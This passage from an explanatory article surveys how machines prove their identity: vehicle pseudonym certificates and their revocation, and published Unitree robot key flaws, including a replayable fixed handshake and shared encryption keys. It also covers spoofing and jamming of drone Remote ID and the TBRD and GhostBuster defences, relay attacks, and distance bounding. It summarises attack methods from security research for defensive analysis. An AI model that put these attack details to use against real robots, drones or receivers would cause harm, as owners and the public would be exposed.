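Only the car can calculate the matching private key, a + f(i), because only the car knows a. The registration authority mixes the public keys, B<sub>i</sub>, with those of other cars before sending them to the certificate authority. The certificate authority picks a random number d<sub>i</sub> for each key and puts B<sub>i</sub> + d<sub>i</sub>G in the certificate. It encrypts the certificate and d<sub>i</sub> so that only the car can read them. The car then adds d<sub>i</sub> to its private key to get the final one, a + f(i) + d<sub>i</sub>.

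The registration authority knows which car made the request but can't recognise its certificates on the road, while the certificate authority knows the certificates but not which car has them. The two authorities would have to collude to track the car. The method relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, so it would need a redesign if large quantum computers made that unsafe.

### From misbehaviour to revocation

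A car with valid certificates may still send false messages because of a fault or an attack. Other cars are supposed to notice anomalies, such as two vehicles claiming to be in the same place, and report them. A misbehaviour authority combines the reports, decides which cars to revoke, and adds them to a public revocation list. The registration authority then stops their supply of new certificates.

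Listing every certificate separately would take too many entries, more than 10 million to cover a year for 10,000 revoked cars with 1,040 certificates each. Instead, every certificate contains a linkage value, and the authority publishes two numbers for each revoked car. Other cars can use these numbers to calculate the linkage values of its certificates for the current week and later weeks. They can't calculate the earlier ones, so revocation doesn't reveal where the car went before it misbehaved.

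Under the design, each receiver must have room for at least 10,000 entries. If all 300 million US vehicles took part, a receiver with the minimum storage would have to leave out some entries once the authority had revoked more than about one vehicle in 30,000.

How the authority should decide is less clear. Brecht and colleagues left the detection algorithms to later work. They list the mass revocation of innocent cars as a possible attack. An attacker with 20 identities might be able to make one false report look like many independent ones.

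The European system also separates a car's long-term identity from its pseudonyms. One authority issues a long-term enrolment credential, and another issues the short-lived authorisation tickets that the car uses as pseudonyms. The enrolment authority is not allowed to issue the tickets, according to *C-ITS ECA Overview*, a guide from the certificate software company Keyfactor.

There has been less agreement about revocation. *The Key to Intelligent Transportation* (2016) reports that standards bodies proposed revoking only the long-term credentials. A car with a month's supply of tickets could then keep misbehaving for a month. *Formal Analysis of V2X Revocation Protocols* (2017) reports that no revocation protocol was in use in vehicles at the time.

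### Vehicle certificates in 2026

The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) proposed in January 2017 to require vehicle-to-vehicle messages in new cars and other light vehicles, but later withdrew the proposal. It also ran a trial certificate system. According to USDOT's *Security Credential Management System (SCMS)*, the trial system was expected to last through December 2020, and an eventual national system was left to private industry.

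Commercial incentives alone had not led private industry to agree on common rules by July 2025. 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025), a report from an association of car and telecoms companies, found no accepted certificate policy for the United States or Canada. Several providers had written their own policies, but without shared rules, a car with one provider's certificates may not trust a car with another's.

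The practice statement of the certificate provider AUTOCRYPT (2026) includes a national manager and "electors" among the participants in its system. In the US design, electors vote on which root authorities (the bodies at the top of the certificate chains) every car should trust.

Europe has a more settled system. The European Commission sets a common certificate policy, whose third release came out in May 2024. Under the Commission's *C-ITS Point of Contact (CPOC) Protocol* (2019), a central contact point collects root authorities' certificates for a single trust list that vehicles across Europe can use. In July 2026, the Commission was publishing the list on a website it was still piloting.

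These documents are good evidence that Europe has common rules and North America is still working on them. They don't show that most cars in either place carry certificates, so a road user can't assume that a passing car has one.

Even if every car used pseudonym certificates, they would not tell a pedestrian which company's driverless taxi was blocking the pavement, because they are designed to hide whose vehicle it is. The US design also includes identification certificates for vehicles that need to identify themselves, for example to enter a closed road. Driverless taxis and delivery robots could use similar certificates in public, since a commercial fleet has less need to hide its movements than a private driver does.

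### When many robots share one key

A shared key removes much of the benefit of cryptography, as a flaw in some Unitree robots showed in 2025. Owners sent Wi-Fi settings to the robot from a phone app over Bluetooth, and the robot used an encryption key to decide whether to accept them. The Go2, G1, H1 and B2 models all used the same key, according to *CVE-2025-60250*, a record in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) adds the R1.

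To gain access, the app only had to encrypt the word "unitree" with this key. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025), which examined the Go2, found that the robot sent no challenge, so the encrypted greeting was the same for every robot and every session. An attacker could have recorded the greeting once and replayed it. A challenge alone would not have solved the problem, because anyone could extract the key from the app. According to IEEE RAS, one of the researchers, Andreas Makris, had published the key in July 2025. Once the robot accepted the greeting, an attacker could hide a command in the Wi-Fi settings and take full control of it.

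This key identified users to the robot, rather than the robot to passers-by, but an identity key shared by many machines would fail in the same way. If a courier put one key in all 200 of its drones, anyone who extracted it from a crashed drone could impersonate any drone in the fleet. The courier could not revoke the key without also locking out every genuine drone.

Unitree also protected the G1's configuration files with a key that was the same on several robots, so copying the key from one robot exposed the others. A second layer of encryption, beneath the first, depended on the individual robot. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) reports that more than 500 attempts to undo this second layer failed, and treats this as proof that tying encryption to hardware works.

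That is weak evidence of security. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues note that the inner layer starts from one of only 2<sup>32</sup> (about 4.3 billion) possible values. Anyone who worked out the rest of the method could try them all in 72 minutes with a computer testing a million values a second. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also credit the G1 with having no hard-coded secrets, which contradicts their own findings about the shared keys.

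By 2026, an attacker needed the individual G1's key, but could get it from Unitree. The robot gave any nearby device an encrypted copy of its key, which only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt. Paganini recounts that the service decrypted the key for anyone with a free account, without checking who owned the robot. Unitree added an ownership check that summer.

Owners could still recover their own robots' keys in late August, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*. This may be acceptable for a key that controls access to the owner's robot, but not for one that proves the robot's identity. A seller could keep a copy of a robot's identity key and use it to pass off another robot as the one they sold.

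Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE that Unitree's record may look worse partly because researchers can easily afford its robots. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) compares six platforms and finds that one has no disclosed vulnerabilities, but also no published independent audit and no public details of how it manages its keys. The lack of disclosed vulnerabilities is therefore weak evidence that the robot is secure.

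### What a valid signature proves

A valid response to a challenge proves that something with access to the private key signed the message after the challenge arrived. To conclude that the response came from the courier's drone, the sender also has to assume that the issuer gave the key to the right machine and that nobody has copied it since.

Even if both assumptions are correct, the signature does not show how the machine will behave. A certificate shows only that a device met the issuer's requirements when it enrolled. The US highway agency FHWA goes too far when it writes that vehicle certificates "prove the device is a trusted actor in the system", because the system still needs to detect misbehaviour by certified devices.

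A signature also doesn't prove a lawful purpose. If a courier's employee sends drone 12 to film through a bedroom window, the drone will pass every check because it has its own key and sound software. Signing the order number helps at the pick-up point because it ties the drone's answer to a specific parcel, but only if nobody has hijacked the drone.

### Checking the software as well as the key

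Remote attestation gives the checker signed evidence of which software a machine has loaded. In a common version, the machine measures its software each time it starts:

1. A small program that nobody can change calculates a hash of the next piece of software before running it.
2. That software does the same for the piece after it, and so on.
3. A secure chip combines each hash with a running value: new value = H(old value, hash of the next piece).
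4. When a checker sends a challenge, the chip signs the challenge and the running value.
5. The checker compares the value with a list of values for approved software.

The running value depends on every piece of software and the order in which the pieces loaded. If an attacker has altered one piece, the final value will be different, and software that loads later can't change it back.

Altered firmware is a realistic danger. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* warns that an attacker could obtain the key material protecting Unitree's firmware updates, alter an update and have a robot trust it. The flaw appeared to affect all the company's robots on sale in February 2026. Attestation could reveal such a change, unless the attacker had also altered the program that takes the first measurement. Signed updates would help prevent the change, because each robot would hold only a public key, which can be used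 to check an update but not to forge one.

Attestation is much less useful against an attack on software that is already running. In the 2026 attack on the G1, Olivier Laflamme sent the robot's Bluetooth program more data than it had room for, which let him run a command of his choice. The attack did not have to change the program's file, so measurements taken at the next start could still match the approved values.

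The checker can at least reject software versions with known flaws, but someone has to know which versions are safe. When The Hacker News reported the G1's flaws in August 2026, it could not confirm which firmware release, if any, fixed them. Someone sending a parcel couldn't judge this alone, so the courier or the manufacturer would have to maintain a list of approved versions. It may also be safer for them to do the check and tell the sender only the result, because showing every passer-by a robot's exact software version would help attackers find vulnerable robots.

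## What has drone Remote ID shown about broadcasting an identity?

Remote ID rules require most drones in the United States and the European Union to broadcast an identifier, their position and their operator's position while they fly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls Remote ID a "digital license plate". Remote ID helps the authorities trace operators who broadcast honestly, but it doesn't prove that a message came from the drone it names.

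### What a drone has to broadcast

*Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) lists what a US drone with built-in Remote ID must broadcast: its serial number or a temporary session ID, its velocity, the time, and whether it has an emergency. The drone must also broadcast its own latitude, longitude and altitude and those of its control station, which is often a controller in the pilot's hands.

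The drone sends this information as plain text over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth and updates its position at least once a second. *Security of ADS-B and Remote ID Systems* (Shi, Caleb and colleagues, 2026) reports that anyone in range can receive it with an ordinary phone or tablet.

The US rule took effect for operators on September 16, 2023, and the FAA's grace period ended in March 2024, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2024). The rule exempts recreational drones under 0.55 pounds (about 250 grams) and flights at sites the FAA has approved for flying without Remote ID. The owner of an older drone can comply by attaching a broadcast module.

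The EU's rules are broadly similar. *GhostBuster*, by Keizer, Sciancalepore and Oligeri, describes both sets of rules as requiring almost every drone to broadcast its identity, its location and the location of its control station.

The broadcast doesn't include the owner's name. In the US, authorised users can look up a drone's registration and flight authorisation through an FAA interface called DiSCVR, but a passer-by can't. The resident of Spring, Texas, who wanted to know whose drones were flying over her home might have traced them to a launch site using a log of broadcast positions, but the log would not have given her a company name or phone number.

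Honest operators lose some privacy and security by broadcasting. Brighente, Conti and colleagues (2024) warn that malicious users can use the broadcasts to track drones and possibly capture them. Someone angry about a drone overhead can also use the control station's broadcast position to find the pilot.

### Enforcement and compliance

Pilots who break the US rule risk fines or licence suspension, according to FLYING's *FAA Remote ID Rule for Drones Takes Full Effect*. Enforcement against drone operators in general has since become stricter. A presidential order of June 2025 called for full enforcement against operators who endanger the public, violate airspace restrictions or use a drone to commit another crime. A missing broadcast is not, by itself, one of these three categories. In response to the order, the FAA (2026) issued a bulletin in January 2026 that requires legal action in certain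 cases. These include flights that endanger the public, according to AAAE's *FAA Establishes New Policy Aimed at Increasing Enforcement Actions*.

Another US rule, Part 108, will cover routine flights beyond the operator's sight, such as deliveries. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final version was still under federal review on December 3, 2026, four days before its legal deadline. The FAA has said the rule will provide a way to share drones' positions over a network in real time. Commercial operators want this because the current broadcast reaches only nearby receivers.

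The main official evidence on how drones behave under Remote ID comes from sensors that record the broadcasts. ASSURE, a university group working for the FAA, placed sensors near US airports for its *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025). One part of the analysis covers 5,171 flights between November 2023 and November 2024. Some drones flew above the 400-foot limit or close to airfields, and many flights were too short for anyone to have much chance of intervening. The report includes the recorded path of a drone that hit the Salesforce Tower in Indianapolis. A follow-up project, *Analyze Drone Traffic*, found that most flights were low, slow and close to the operator, but a significant share exceeded the altitude limits on the FAA's maps for controlled airspace.

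These records show that pilots who obey the broadcast rule sometimes break other rules. The records can't show what share of drones broadcast, because a Remote ID sensor doesn't detect a drone that isn't broadcasting. To measure that share, researchers would need radar or cameras beside the sensors to count those drones.

A broadcast also has little effect if nobody uses it. GAO's *Drones* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that the state, local and tribal police forces it contacted knew little about Remote ID. By January 2026 the FAA had developed DiSCVR, and in March it showed police at a conference how to look up drones. The Department of Homeland Security expected to finish its own Remote ID app for police by August 2025, but GAO still lists its recommendation on the app as open.

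### Why a receiver can't check the basic broadcast

A broadcast serial number is easy to copy because every receiver in range gets it. *TBRD* (Veara, Moy and colleagues, 2025) points out that US rules specify what a drone must send but do not require authentication. The technical standard, published by ASTM, allows digital signatures, but a receiver has to contact an online service to check them.

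In much controlled airspace, crewed aircraft must broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B, which doesn't authenticate its messages either. Common ADS-B messages end with a 24-bit check value that reveals accidental errors, but a forger can calculate the correct value for a false message.

| | Aircraft ADS-B | Drone Remote ID |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | Aviation equipment, mainly at 1090 MHz | Wi-Fi or Bluetooth |
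| Range | About 500 km | Up to about 15 km by Wi-Fi |
| Typical operators | Owners of expensive aircraft under strict rules | Anyone who buys a drone, including untrained pilots |
| Flight paths | Usually known in advance | Often unpredictable |
| Authentication | None | None in the basic broadcast |

According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026), large numbers of small drones would crowd ADS-B's radio channels, so regulators didn't extend the system to them.

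ADS-B suggests that a broadcast can be useful without authentication. Shi and colleagues cite a study that found small aircraft using ADS-B were 53% less likely to have an accident and 89% less likely to have a fatal one. Aircraft with the equipment may differ in other ways, such as age, so ADS-B may not account for all of the reduction. The system was also designed to prevent accidents between pilots who want to avoid each other and so have little reason to lie.

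### Invented drones and missing messages

Free software can already make cheap hardware broadcast any chosen Remote ID position, according to *RSS-Based Verification of Drone Remote ID Position Claims with Unknown Transmit Power* (Dickerson, Guvenc and colleagues, 2026). The talk *Not the Drones You're Looking For* describes forging both drones and their operators. It covers research on receivers for two protocols, the drone manufacturer DJI's own and an open version of the ASTM standard.

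Veara and colleagues simulated how false Remote ID messages affect drones that use Remote ID to avoid one another. Four drones started at the corners of a 40-metre square and flew to the opposite corners. When an attacker added five fake drones, all four real drones changed their paths to avoid them, though none collided. The simulation sent messages over a computer network instead of by radio, so it shows how drones might react to false messages but not how reliably an attacker could deliver them.

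An attacker can also make a real drone disappear from a guard's screen. The security company Nozomi Networks found a flaw in one receiver model, the DroneScout ds230, that could make it drop real drones' messages and report false information instead. It found two other flaws in the same device, one of which allowed malicious firmware updates, according to Industrial Cyber's *Nozomi Networks detects three vulnerabilities in BlueMark DroneScout ds230 Remote ID receiver*. Signing the drones' messages would not necessarily solve this, because a guard who sees only the receiver's output has to trust the receiver to check the signatures.

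Jamming can suppress messages too. An attacker who transmits false satellite navigation signals can even make an honest drone broadcast the wrong position.

False messages could also harm innocent people. Veara and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack in which someone records a registered drone's messages and replays them near a stadium during a flight ban, so that the operator appears to be breaking the law.

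### Revealing the key after the message

One way to authenticate a broadcast is to add a message authentication code, a short value calculated from the message and a secret key. As with the secret signal in a robot's movements, anyone who can check the code can also forge one, so a drone can't safely give its key to every passer-by.

A protocol called TESLA solves this problem by revealing each key only after it is too late to forge a message with it. Europe's Galileo navigation satellites already use TESLA. In October 2025, Veara and colleagues proposed using it for Remote ID in a system called TBRD.

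Suppose a flight lasts four seconds, with one key for each second. Before take-off, the pilot's phone picks a random key, K<sub>5</sub>, and makes a chain by repeatedly applying a hash function, H:

K<sub>4</sub> = H(K<sub>5</sub>), K<sub>3</sub> = H(K<sub>4</sub>), K<sub>2</sub> = H(K<sub>3</sub>), K<sub>1</sub> = H(K<sub>2</sub>), K<sub>0</sub> = H(K<sub>1</sub>)

K<sub>2</sub> is easy to calculate from K<sub>3</sub>, but there is no practical way to calculate K<sub>4</sub> from K<sub>3</sub>. The phone keeps K<sub>5</sub> in its secure hardware, loads K<sub>1</sub> to K<sub>4</sub> onto the drone and sends K<sub>0</sub> to a trusted server. The server also records the drone's identifier and the flight's start time.

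The drone uses the keys in the opposite order from the one in which the phone made them:

| Second | Message | Key used for its code | Key revealed | Message a receiver can now check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M<sub>1</sub> | K<sub>1</sub> | K<sub>0</sub> | None |
| 2 | M<sub>2</sub> | K<sub>2</sub> | K<sub>1</sub> | M<sub>1</sub> |
| 3 | M<sub>3</sub> | K<sub>3</sub> | K<sub>2</sub> | M<sub>2</sub> |
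| 4 | M<sub>4</sub> | K<sub>4</sub> | K<sub>3</sub> | M<sub>3</sub> |

A fifth broadcast would have to reveal K<sub>4</sub> before anyone could check M<sub>4</sub>.

Imagine that a police officer arrives late and receives only the third and fourth broadcasts. The officer's phone can check M<sub>3</sub> in three steps:

1. It uses K<sub>3</sub>, which arrived with M<sub>4</sub>, to recalculate the code for M<sub>3</sub>. If the result matches, someone with K<sub>3</sub> produced the code, and nobody has altered the message since.
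2. It hashes K<sub>3</sub> three times and compares the result with the K<sub>0</sub> on the server. A match shows that K<sub>3</sub> belongs to the registered flight. (The example in the TBRD paper uses four hashes, but under the paper's own definition three lead to K<sub>0</sub>.)
3. It checks that M<sub>3</sub> arrived less than three seconds after the start of the flight. After that, the drone may already have revealed K<sub>3</sub>, and anyone could have used it.

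The officer doesn't need the first two broadcasts. If a receiver hears M<sub>1</sub> but misses M<sub>2</sub>, it can still calculate K<sub>1</sub> by hashing a later key, so a lost message only delays the check. A receiver without an internet connection can save the messages and consult the server later.

In the drone simulation, Veara and colleagues increased the number of fake drones to ten and gave the attacker full knowledge of TBRD. The attacker could make a valid chain of keys but couldn't register the chain's K<sub>0</sub> with the server, so the real drones ignored the fake ones.

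### What TBRD costs and assumes

TBRD adds 68 bytes to each broadcast: a 4-byte counter, a 32-byte code and a 32-byte key. Veara and colleagues compared this with a 139-byte digital signature. On a cheap microcontroller of a type common in Remote ID transmitters, calculating the code took 10 milliseconds and calculating the signature took 1.2 seconds. A drone has to broadcast every second, so that microcontroller could not have signed every message in time. The code also used about 200 times less energy than the signature, based on the measured power and time.

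This comparison favours TBRD because the signature used a 512-bit elliptic curve, chosen to match the theoretical strength of TBRD's codes. Many systems use 256-bit curves, which are weaker in theory, but no known practical attack can break them with an ordinary computer. A Schnorr signature on a 256-bit curve can fit into 64 bytes, slightly less than TBRD's 68, and is faster to calculate than one on a 512-bit curve. TBRD could also save space by shortening its codes, as Galileo does.

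TBRD requires the drone and the receiver to have roughly synchronised clocks, which Veara and colleagues assume they get from satellite navigation. The receiver also needs the start time, the length of each interval and the delay before the drone reveals each key. If the drone sends M<sub>3</sub> after revealing K<sub>3</sub>, the receiver can't distinguish the message from a forgery. This could happen by accident, because a Wi-Fi transmitter waits when its channel is busy. TBRD therefore lets the drone transmit only during part of each interval and requires it to discard any message that misses its slot.

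Even with perfect timing, a receiver can't detect a false message until the next key arrives. A police officer can wait one second, but two drones heading toward each other, each flying at 15 metres a second, would get 30 metres closer in that time.

Veara and colleagues copied TBRD's keys to the drone's transmitter by hand instead of building a secure way to load them, so that step remains untested. TBRD depends on a trustworthy server, and an intruder who took over the pilot's phone might obtain keys before the drone used them. An attacker could also pass all three checks by rebroadcasting a genuine message elsewhere within the same second, although the message would still give the real drone's position.

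### Signed Remote ID

The DRIP working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is developing authentication for Remote ID. According to Shi and colleagues, the group wants to provide strong authentication and help authorised parties contact a drone's pilot. Its design allows for observers from both public safety agencies and the general public.

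A receiver that already has a trusted copy of the drone's public key can check a DRIP signature as soon as the message arrives, but a receiver using TBRD has to wait for the next key before it can check a message.

TBRD is safer than a long-term signing key if someone captures the drone, because the thief gets only the keys for the current flight. A thief who extracted a long-term key could impersonate the drone until the issuer revoked the key, although a secure chip would make extraction much harder.

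Both methods have a more basic limit, because a drone with a valid key can sign a false position as easily as a true one, as Dickerson and colleagues point out.

### Checking the position against the radio signal

A signal usually gets weaker with distance, so its strength gives a rough idea of how far away the transmitter is. Keizer and colleagues used this to detect drones that broadcast false positions. Their system, GhostBuster, estimates the distance in metres as:

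d = 10<sup>(P − r − L)/(10γ)</sup>

Here P is the power the drone transmits, r is the power the receiver measures, L is the loss over the first metre and γ describes how quickly the signal weakens after that. With several receivers, GhostBuster combines the distances to estimate the drone's position. It raises an alarm if the estimated and claimed positions are further apart than a set threshold.

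The estimates are rough because buildings, terrain and reflections also affect signal strength. Keizer and colleagues fitted the formula to recordings of three drones at a Dutch military site. For the drone it fitted best, a typical error was about 3.5 decibels, enough to make a drone 500 metres away appear to be 280 or 900 metres away.

One receiver could therefore detect a false position only when it was far from the drone's real location. Using nine messages, GhostBuster caught 95% of one drone's false positions when they were about 2.5 kilometres from its real location. For another drone, they had to be more than 3 kilometres away. With 12 receivers and five messages, GhostBuster reached the same rate at 364 metres for the easiest drone to check and 1,175 metres for the hardest. The recordings came from a single sensor, so Keizer and colleagues modelled what the other receivers would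 have measured. They also assumed that no messages were lost and that drones transmit at a known maximum power.

An operator faking a drone's position could adjust its transmission power to fool one receiver whose location they know. Fooling several receivers at once is harder, because a power level that matches the false position at one receiver usually won't match it at the others.

In October 2026, Dickerson and colleagues studied a harder version of the problem, in which the drone's power and how quickly its signal weakens are both unknown. They simulated six receivers in a ring and a drone that misreported its position by 200 metres. Their method detected 67% of these false positions after 20 messages, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. A method like GhostBuster's, adapted to the same conditions, detected only 1%, even with a false alarm rate of 1%.

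A false position is not always easier to detect when it is farther from the drone's true position. If a drone claims to be very far away, the claimed position is almost the same distance from every receiver, so an unknown transmission power can explain most of the mismatch in signal strength. In one direction, no method that treats both quantities as completely unknown could detect 90% of false positions with a 0.1% false alarm rate, however far away the drone claimed to be. In practice, a guard could reject a claim that would require an implausibly powerful transmitter, but a drone above a prison yard only has to claim to be a few hundred metres outside the fence.

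In this simulation, knowing the drone's true transmission power would increase the evidence against the worst lies ninefold. The Remote ID message has no field for transmission power, and if one were added, a dishonest operator could enter a false value. Dickerson and colleagues suggest certified power classes as one way to provide this information.

### When only honest operators comply

Someone smuggling drugs into a prison can switch Remote ID off, and none of these checks will detect a drone that sends nothing. Keizer and colleagues leave such drones to radar and other detection systems. But if most honest operators broadcast Remote ID, a drone's failure to do so becomes useful evidence of misuse.

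Better compliance with a broadcast rule by honest operators makes hostile drones easier to find, even if hostile operators never comply. Suppose radar detects 1,000 drones near a prison over a year, and ten are hostile. Without a broadcast rule, the guards would know only that one drone in 100 was hostile. Now suppose there is a rule, and all ten hostile drones are silent. If 5% of the other 990 also fail to broadcast, about 60 drones will be silent, and roughly one in six of those will be hostile. If only 1% of the 990 fail to broadcast, about half of the silent drones will be hostile.

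This works only if the guards have another way to detect drones and if hostile drones broadcast nothing. A smuggler could instead broadcast a number copied from a delivery drone and blend in with legitimate drones. Authentication would make this much harder, because the smuggler would have to broadcast nothing, register a drone or take control of someone else's.

Remote ID works best against careless operators. If a hobbyist flies too close to an airport and isn't trying to hide, the drone broadcasts the controller's position as well as its own. A police officer with a suitable phone could then find the hobbyist without identifying the drone by sight, if the flight lasted long enough for the officer to get there.

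## How can an observer tell that a credential belongs to the machine in view?

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key has answered, but not where that holder is. In a relay attack on someone sending a parcel, an impostor drone hovers in front of the sender and forwards the phone's challenge to an accomplice near the courier's real drone. The real drone signs the challenge as it would for any customer, and the signature is relayed back to the phone. To confirm that the drone in view produced the signature, the phone has to check something that depends on the signing drone's location, such as how quickly it replies or what its microphones and cameras pick up.

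### Relay attacks in practice

Thieves have stolen cars by relaying signals between one device near the car and another near the owner's key. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) note in *G2Auth* that the equipment can cost as little as $22. Wu and Zeng point out that with drones, the attacker doesn't have to approach the victim in person.

The attacker also has to separate the drone from its customer. They could do this by faking satellite signals, or by exploiting ordinary satellite positioning errors near tall buildings when several people are waiting in a square. They could also copy the Bluetooth beacons that some drones use to find their destination.

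Wu and colleagues support their case for this threat with the car thefts and with criminals who have posed as delivery workers. They cite no recorded thefts by impostor drones, and the attackers in their experiment were volunteers. This is good evidence that relays can defeat radio checks, but it doesn't show how often anyone impersonates a delivery drone.

### Copied codes and blinking lights

An attacker can relay a visual code even though a camera has to see it. In Google's proposal, the drone scans a code on the customer's phone before releasing a package. An attacker's drone could scan the code first and send the image to an accomplice, who would show it to the real drone on another phone and receive the package. A code displayed on a robot's body has the same weakness. Changing the code for every encounter would defeat a printed copy, but an attacker could still relay the new code live.

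The phone and the drone could try to detect the copying by its delay. The phone would record when it displayed the code, and the drone would record when its camera saw it. Wu and colleagues calculated how much time a copy would add if the attacker used a camera that takes 240 frames a second and a screen that refreshes 144 times a second:

1/240 s + 1/144 s ≈ 11.1 milliseconds

Most phone screens at the time refreshed 60 times a second, or once every 16.7 milliseconds. The customer's screen could therefore cause a longer delay than the attack, and the drone's camera adds more. Forwarding the signal by radio takes a negligible 20 microseconds or less.

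Blinking the phone's flashlight in a random pattern fails for the same reason. The drone's camera can't record a flash until its next frame, and an attacker could copy the pattern faster with a simple light sensor.

Signal strength also cannot reliably show that a credential comes from the machine in view. Bluetooth devices have traditionally used it to estimate distance to within about three to five metres. *Interference-Aware Tone Selection for Bluetooth Channel Sounding* (2026) warns that an attacker can amplify a relayed signal to make a distant device appear nearby.

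### Timing the reply

An attacker can amplify a radio signal but can't make it travel faster than light. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) traces the use of this limit against relay attacks to distance-bounding protocols, which Brands and Chaum introduced in 1994. The phone sends a challenge, times the reply and calculates the distance:

d = c × (T<sub>round</sub> − T<sub>reply</sub>) ÷ 2

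Here c is the speed of light, T<sub>round</sub> is the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply, and T<sub>reply</sub> is how long the drone takes to respond. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second). If a drone is six metres away and takes 1,000 nanoseconds to respond, the phone receives the reply after 1,040 nanoseconds. The phone subtracts the 1,000 and halves the remaining 40 to get 20 nanoseconds, the time light takes to travel six metres.

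If the real drone is 600 metres away, the signals take at least 4,000 nanoseconds for the round trip, however good the attacker's equipment is. Any delay in the relay makes the drone appear farther away. An extra 20 microseconds, which a camera would never detect, adds three kilometres.

The same sensitivity makes the method difficult to build. An unexpected delay of one microsecond in the drone's response adds 150 metres to the measured distance. Computing a signature takes far too long, so the drone needs a simpler way to answer. In a well-known protocol by Hancke and Kuhn, the phone and the drone first use a shared secret to compute two strings of random-looking bits. In each round, the phone sends a 0 or a 1 to select a string, and the drone immediately returns the next bit from it.

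An attacker close to the phone could guess the phone's choices and question the real drone in advance. Each guess is right half the time, which gives the attacker the correct bit. When a guess is wrong, the attacker has to guess the bit and is right half the time. The attacker therefore has a 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 chance of passing one round, and the chance of passing all 32 is (3/4)<sup>32</sup>, or about one in 10,000.

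### Making a distant machine seem close

A relay can't speed up a signal, but an attacker may be able to make a receiver misjudge when the signal arrived. *Ghost Peak* (Leu, Camurati and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this on ultra-wideband chips, which many phones and cars use to measure distance. These chips send secret sequences of pulses, each about two nanoseconds long. Even if an attacker could send each pulse a full pulse length early, the measured distance would shrink by less than 60 centimetres.

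The weakness is in how the receiver searches for the signal. Walls and other objects reflect it, and the reflections can be stronger than the part that travelled in a straight line, so the receiver checks for a fainter copy that arrived before the strongest one. Leu and colleagues injected pulses that the receiver registered as this earlier copy. With a $65 device and no knowledge of the key, they made chips 12 metres apart measure a distance of zero in up to 4% of attempts.

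A phone could require several short measurements in a row. If an attacker had an independent 4% chance of passing each one, they would pass three in a row about once in 16,000 tries, but the attempts may not be independent.

Bluetooth has had a distance-measuring method, Channel Sounding, since version 6.0. It combines reply times with measurements of the signal's phase at many frequencies and is accurate to about one metre. It uses a much narrower range of frequencies than ultra-wideband, so each symbol in its signal lasts longer and gives an attacker more time to alter it. *Security Analysis of Time-of-Arrival Estimation via Cross-Correlation under Narrow-Band Conditions* (Anliker, Coppola and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit that reshapes each symbol so that it seems to arrive early. In simulation, the circuit shortened distances measured by reply time by up to 18 metres. The researchers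 also built a prototype of the circuit.

Reductions of this size could let a thief steal a car whose key is just inside the owner's front door. They would matter less in the parcel case, because a drone 600 metres away would still appear to be more than 580 metres away.

Wu and colleagues rejected distance bounding in 2022 because it needed special hardware that few users had. That objection is weaker now that Bluetooth includes a similar method, although the phone and the drone must both support it. Ling and colleagues tested distance bounding on ordinary devices and reported a balanced accuracy of 23.6% at six metres and 0.9% at 18 metres. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of genuine users accepted and the share of impostors rejected, so a system that rejected everyone would score 50%. A score of 0.9% would mean the system was wrong nearly every time, which is hard to explain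 by imprecise timing alone, so these figures are poor evidence about the method.

### Comparing what the drone and the phone hear

Wu and Zeng's system, H2Auth, checks whether the phone and the drone are picking up the sound of the same motors. Both record for three seconds and exchange the recordings over an encrypted channel. In a relay attack, the phone records the attacker's drone while the courier's drone records itself, so the recordings should differ.

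H2Auth does not need an acoustic fingerprint, so it still works when a drone has a new propeller or carries a heavy parcel. In one test, a full load raised a drone's strongest tone from 348 Hz to 412 Hz, but both devices would pick up the same change.

The recordings still differ in some ways because the drone's microphone is next to its motors, while the phone also picks up voices and traffic. H2Auth therefore compares only the frequencies around the drone's strongest tone, which it divides into five narrow bands. For each band it calculates the cross-correlation:

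c(l) = Σ X(i) × Y(i − l)

X and Y are the two recordings, and l is how far the system shifts one of them in time. After scaling, a value of 1 means the recordings have the same shape. A classifier uses the highest value from each band to decide whether the recordings match.

In tests with five drones, the equal error rate was 0.3%, meaning that the false match and false non-match rates were both 0.3% at the threshold where they are equal. This somewhat overstates the method's accuracy because only two of the five drones were the same model, so about 90% of the mismatched recordings came from different models. For the two drones of the same model, the false match rate fell from 0.6% to zero when the genuine drone made small random movements.

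An attacker who knows about H2Auth could relay the sound as well as the radio messages. Wu and Zeng recorded the real drone and played the sound near the phone. When the playback reached 70 decibels at the phone, the recordings matched in 95.5% of attempts. To stop this, they trained a second classifier to detect loudspeakers. About 75% of a live drone's sound energy was below 500 Hz, compared with less than 50% when a loudspeaker was also playing. The classifier worked well on loudspeakers it had not been trained on, but Wu and Zeng tested only three, and one with stronger bass might be harder to detect.

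The attacker could also play the same loud noise near both devices. The noise would have to be louder than 100 decibels to drown out the drone's motors, so H2Auth checks the sound level at the drone. In very noisy places, this check has little margin for distinguishing an attack from background noise. Background noise of 95 decibels would raise the reading for a typical small drone from 99.3 to 100.7 decibels, and an attack at 100 decibels would raise it to 102.7. The drone's own noise varied by 1.8 decibels either way, nearly as much as the 2-decibel difference between those readings. The problem is smaller at the test sites, such as a town plaza and a garden with a lawnmower running, where the background was only 65 to 73 decibels.

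H2Auth takes about five seconds and works best within about five metres. It would be less suitable for a quiet machine, such as a stationary electric car.

### Matching a movement

G2Auth, the earlier system by Wu and colleagues, compares what the phone feels with what the drone sees:

1. The user faces the drone and waves the phone eight times, while the G2Auth app keeps the phone's flashlight on.
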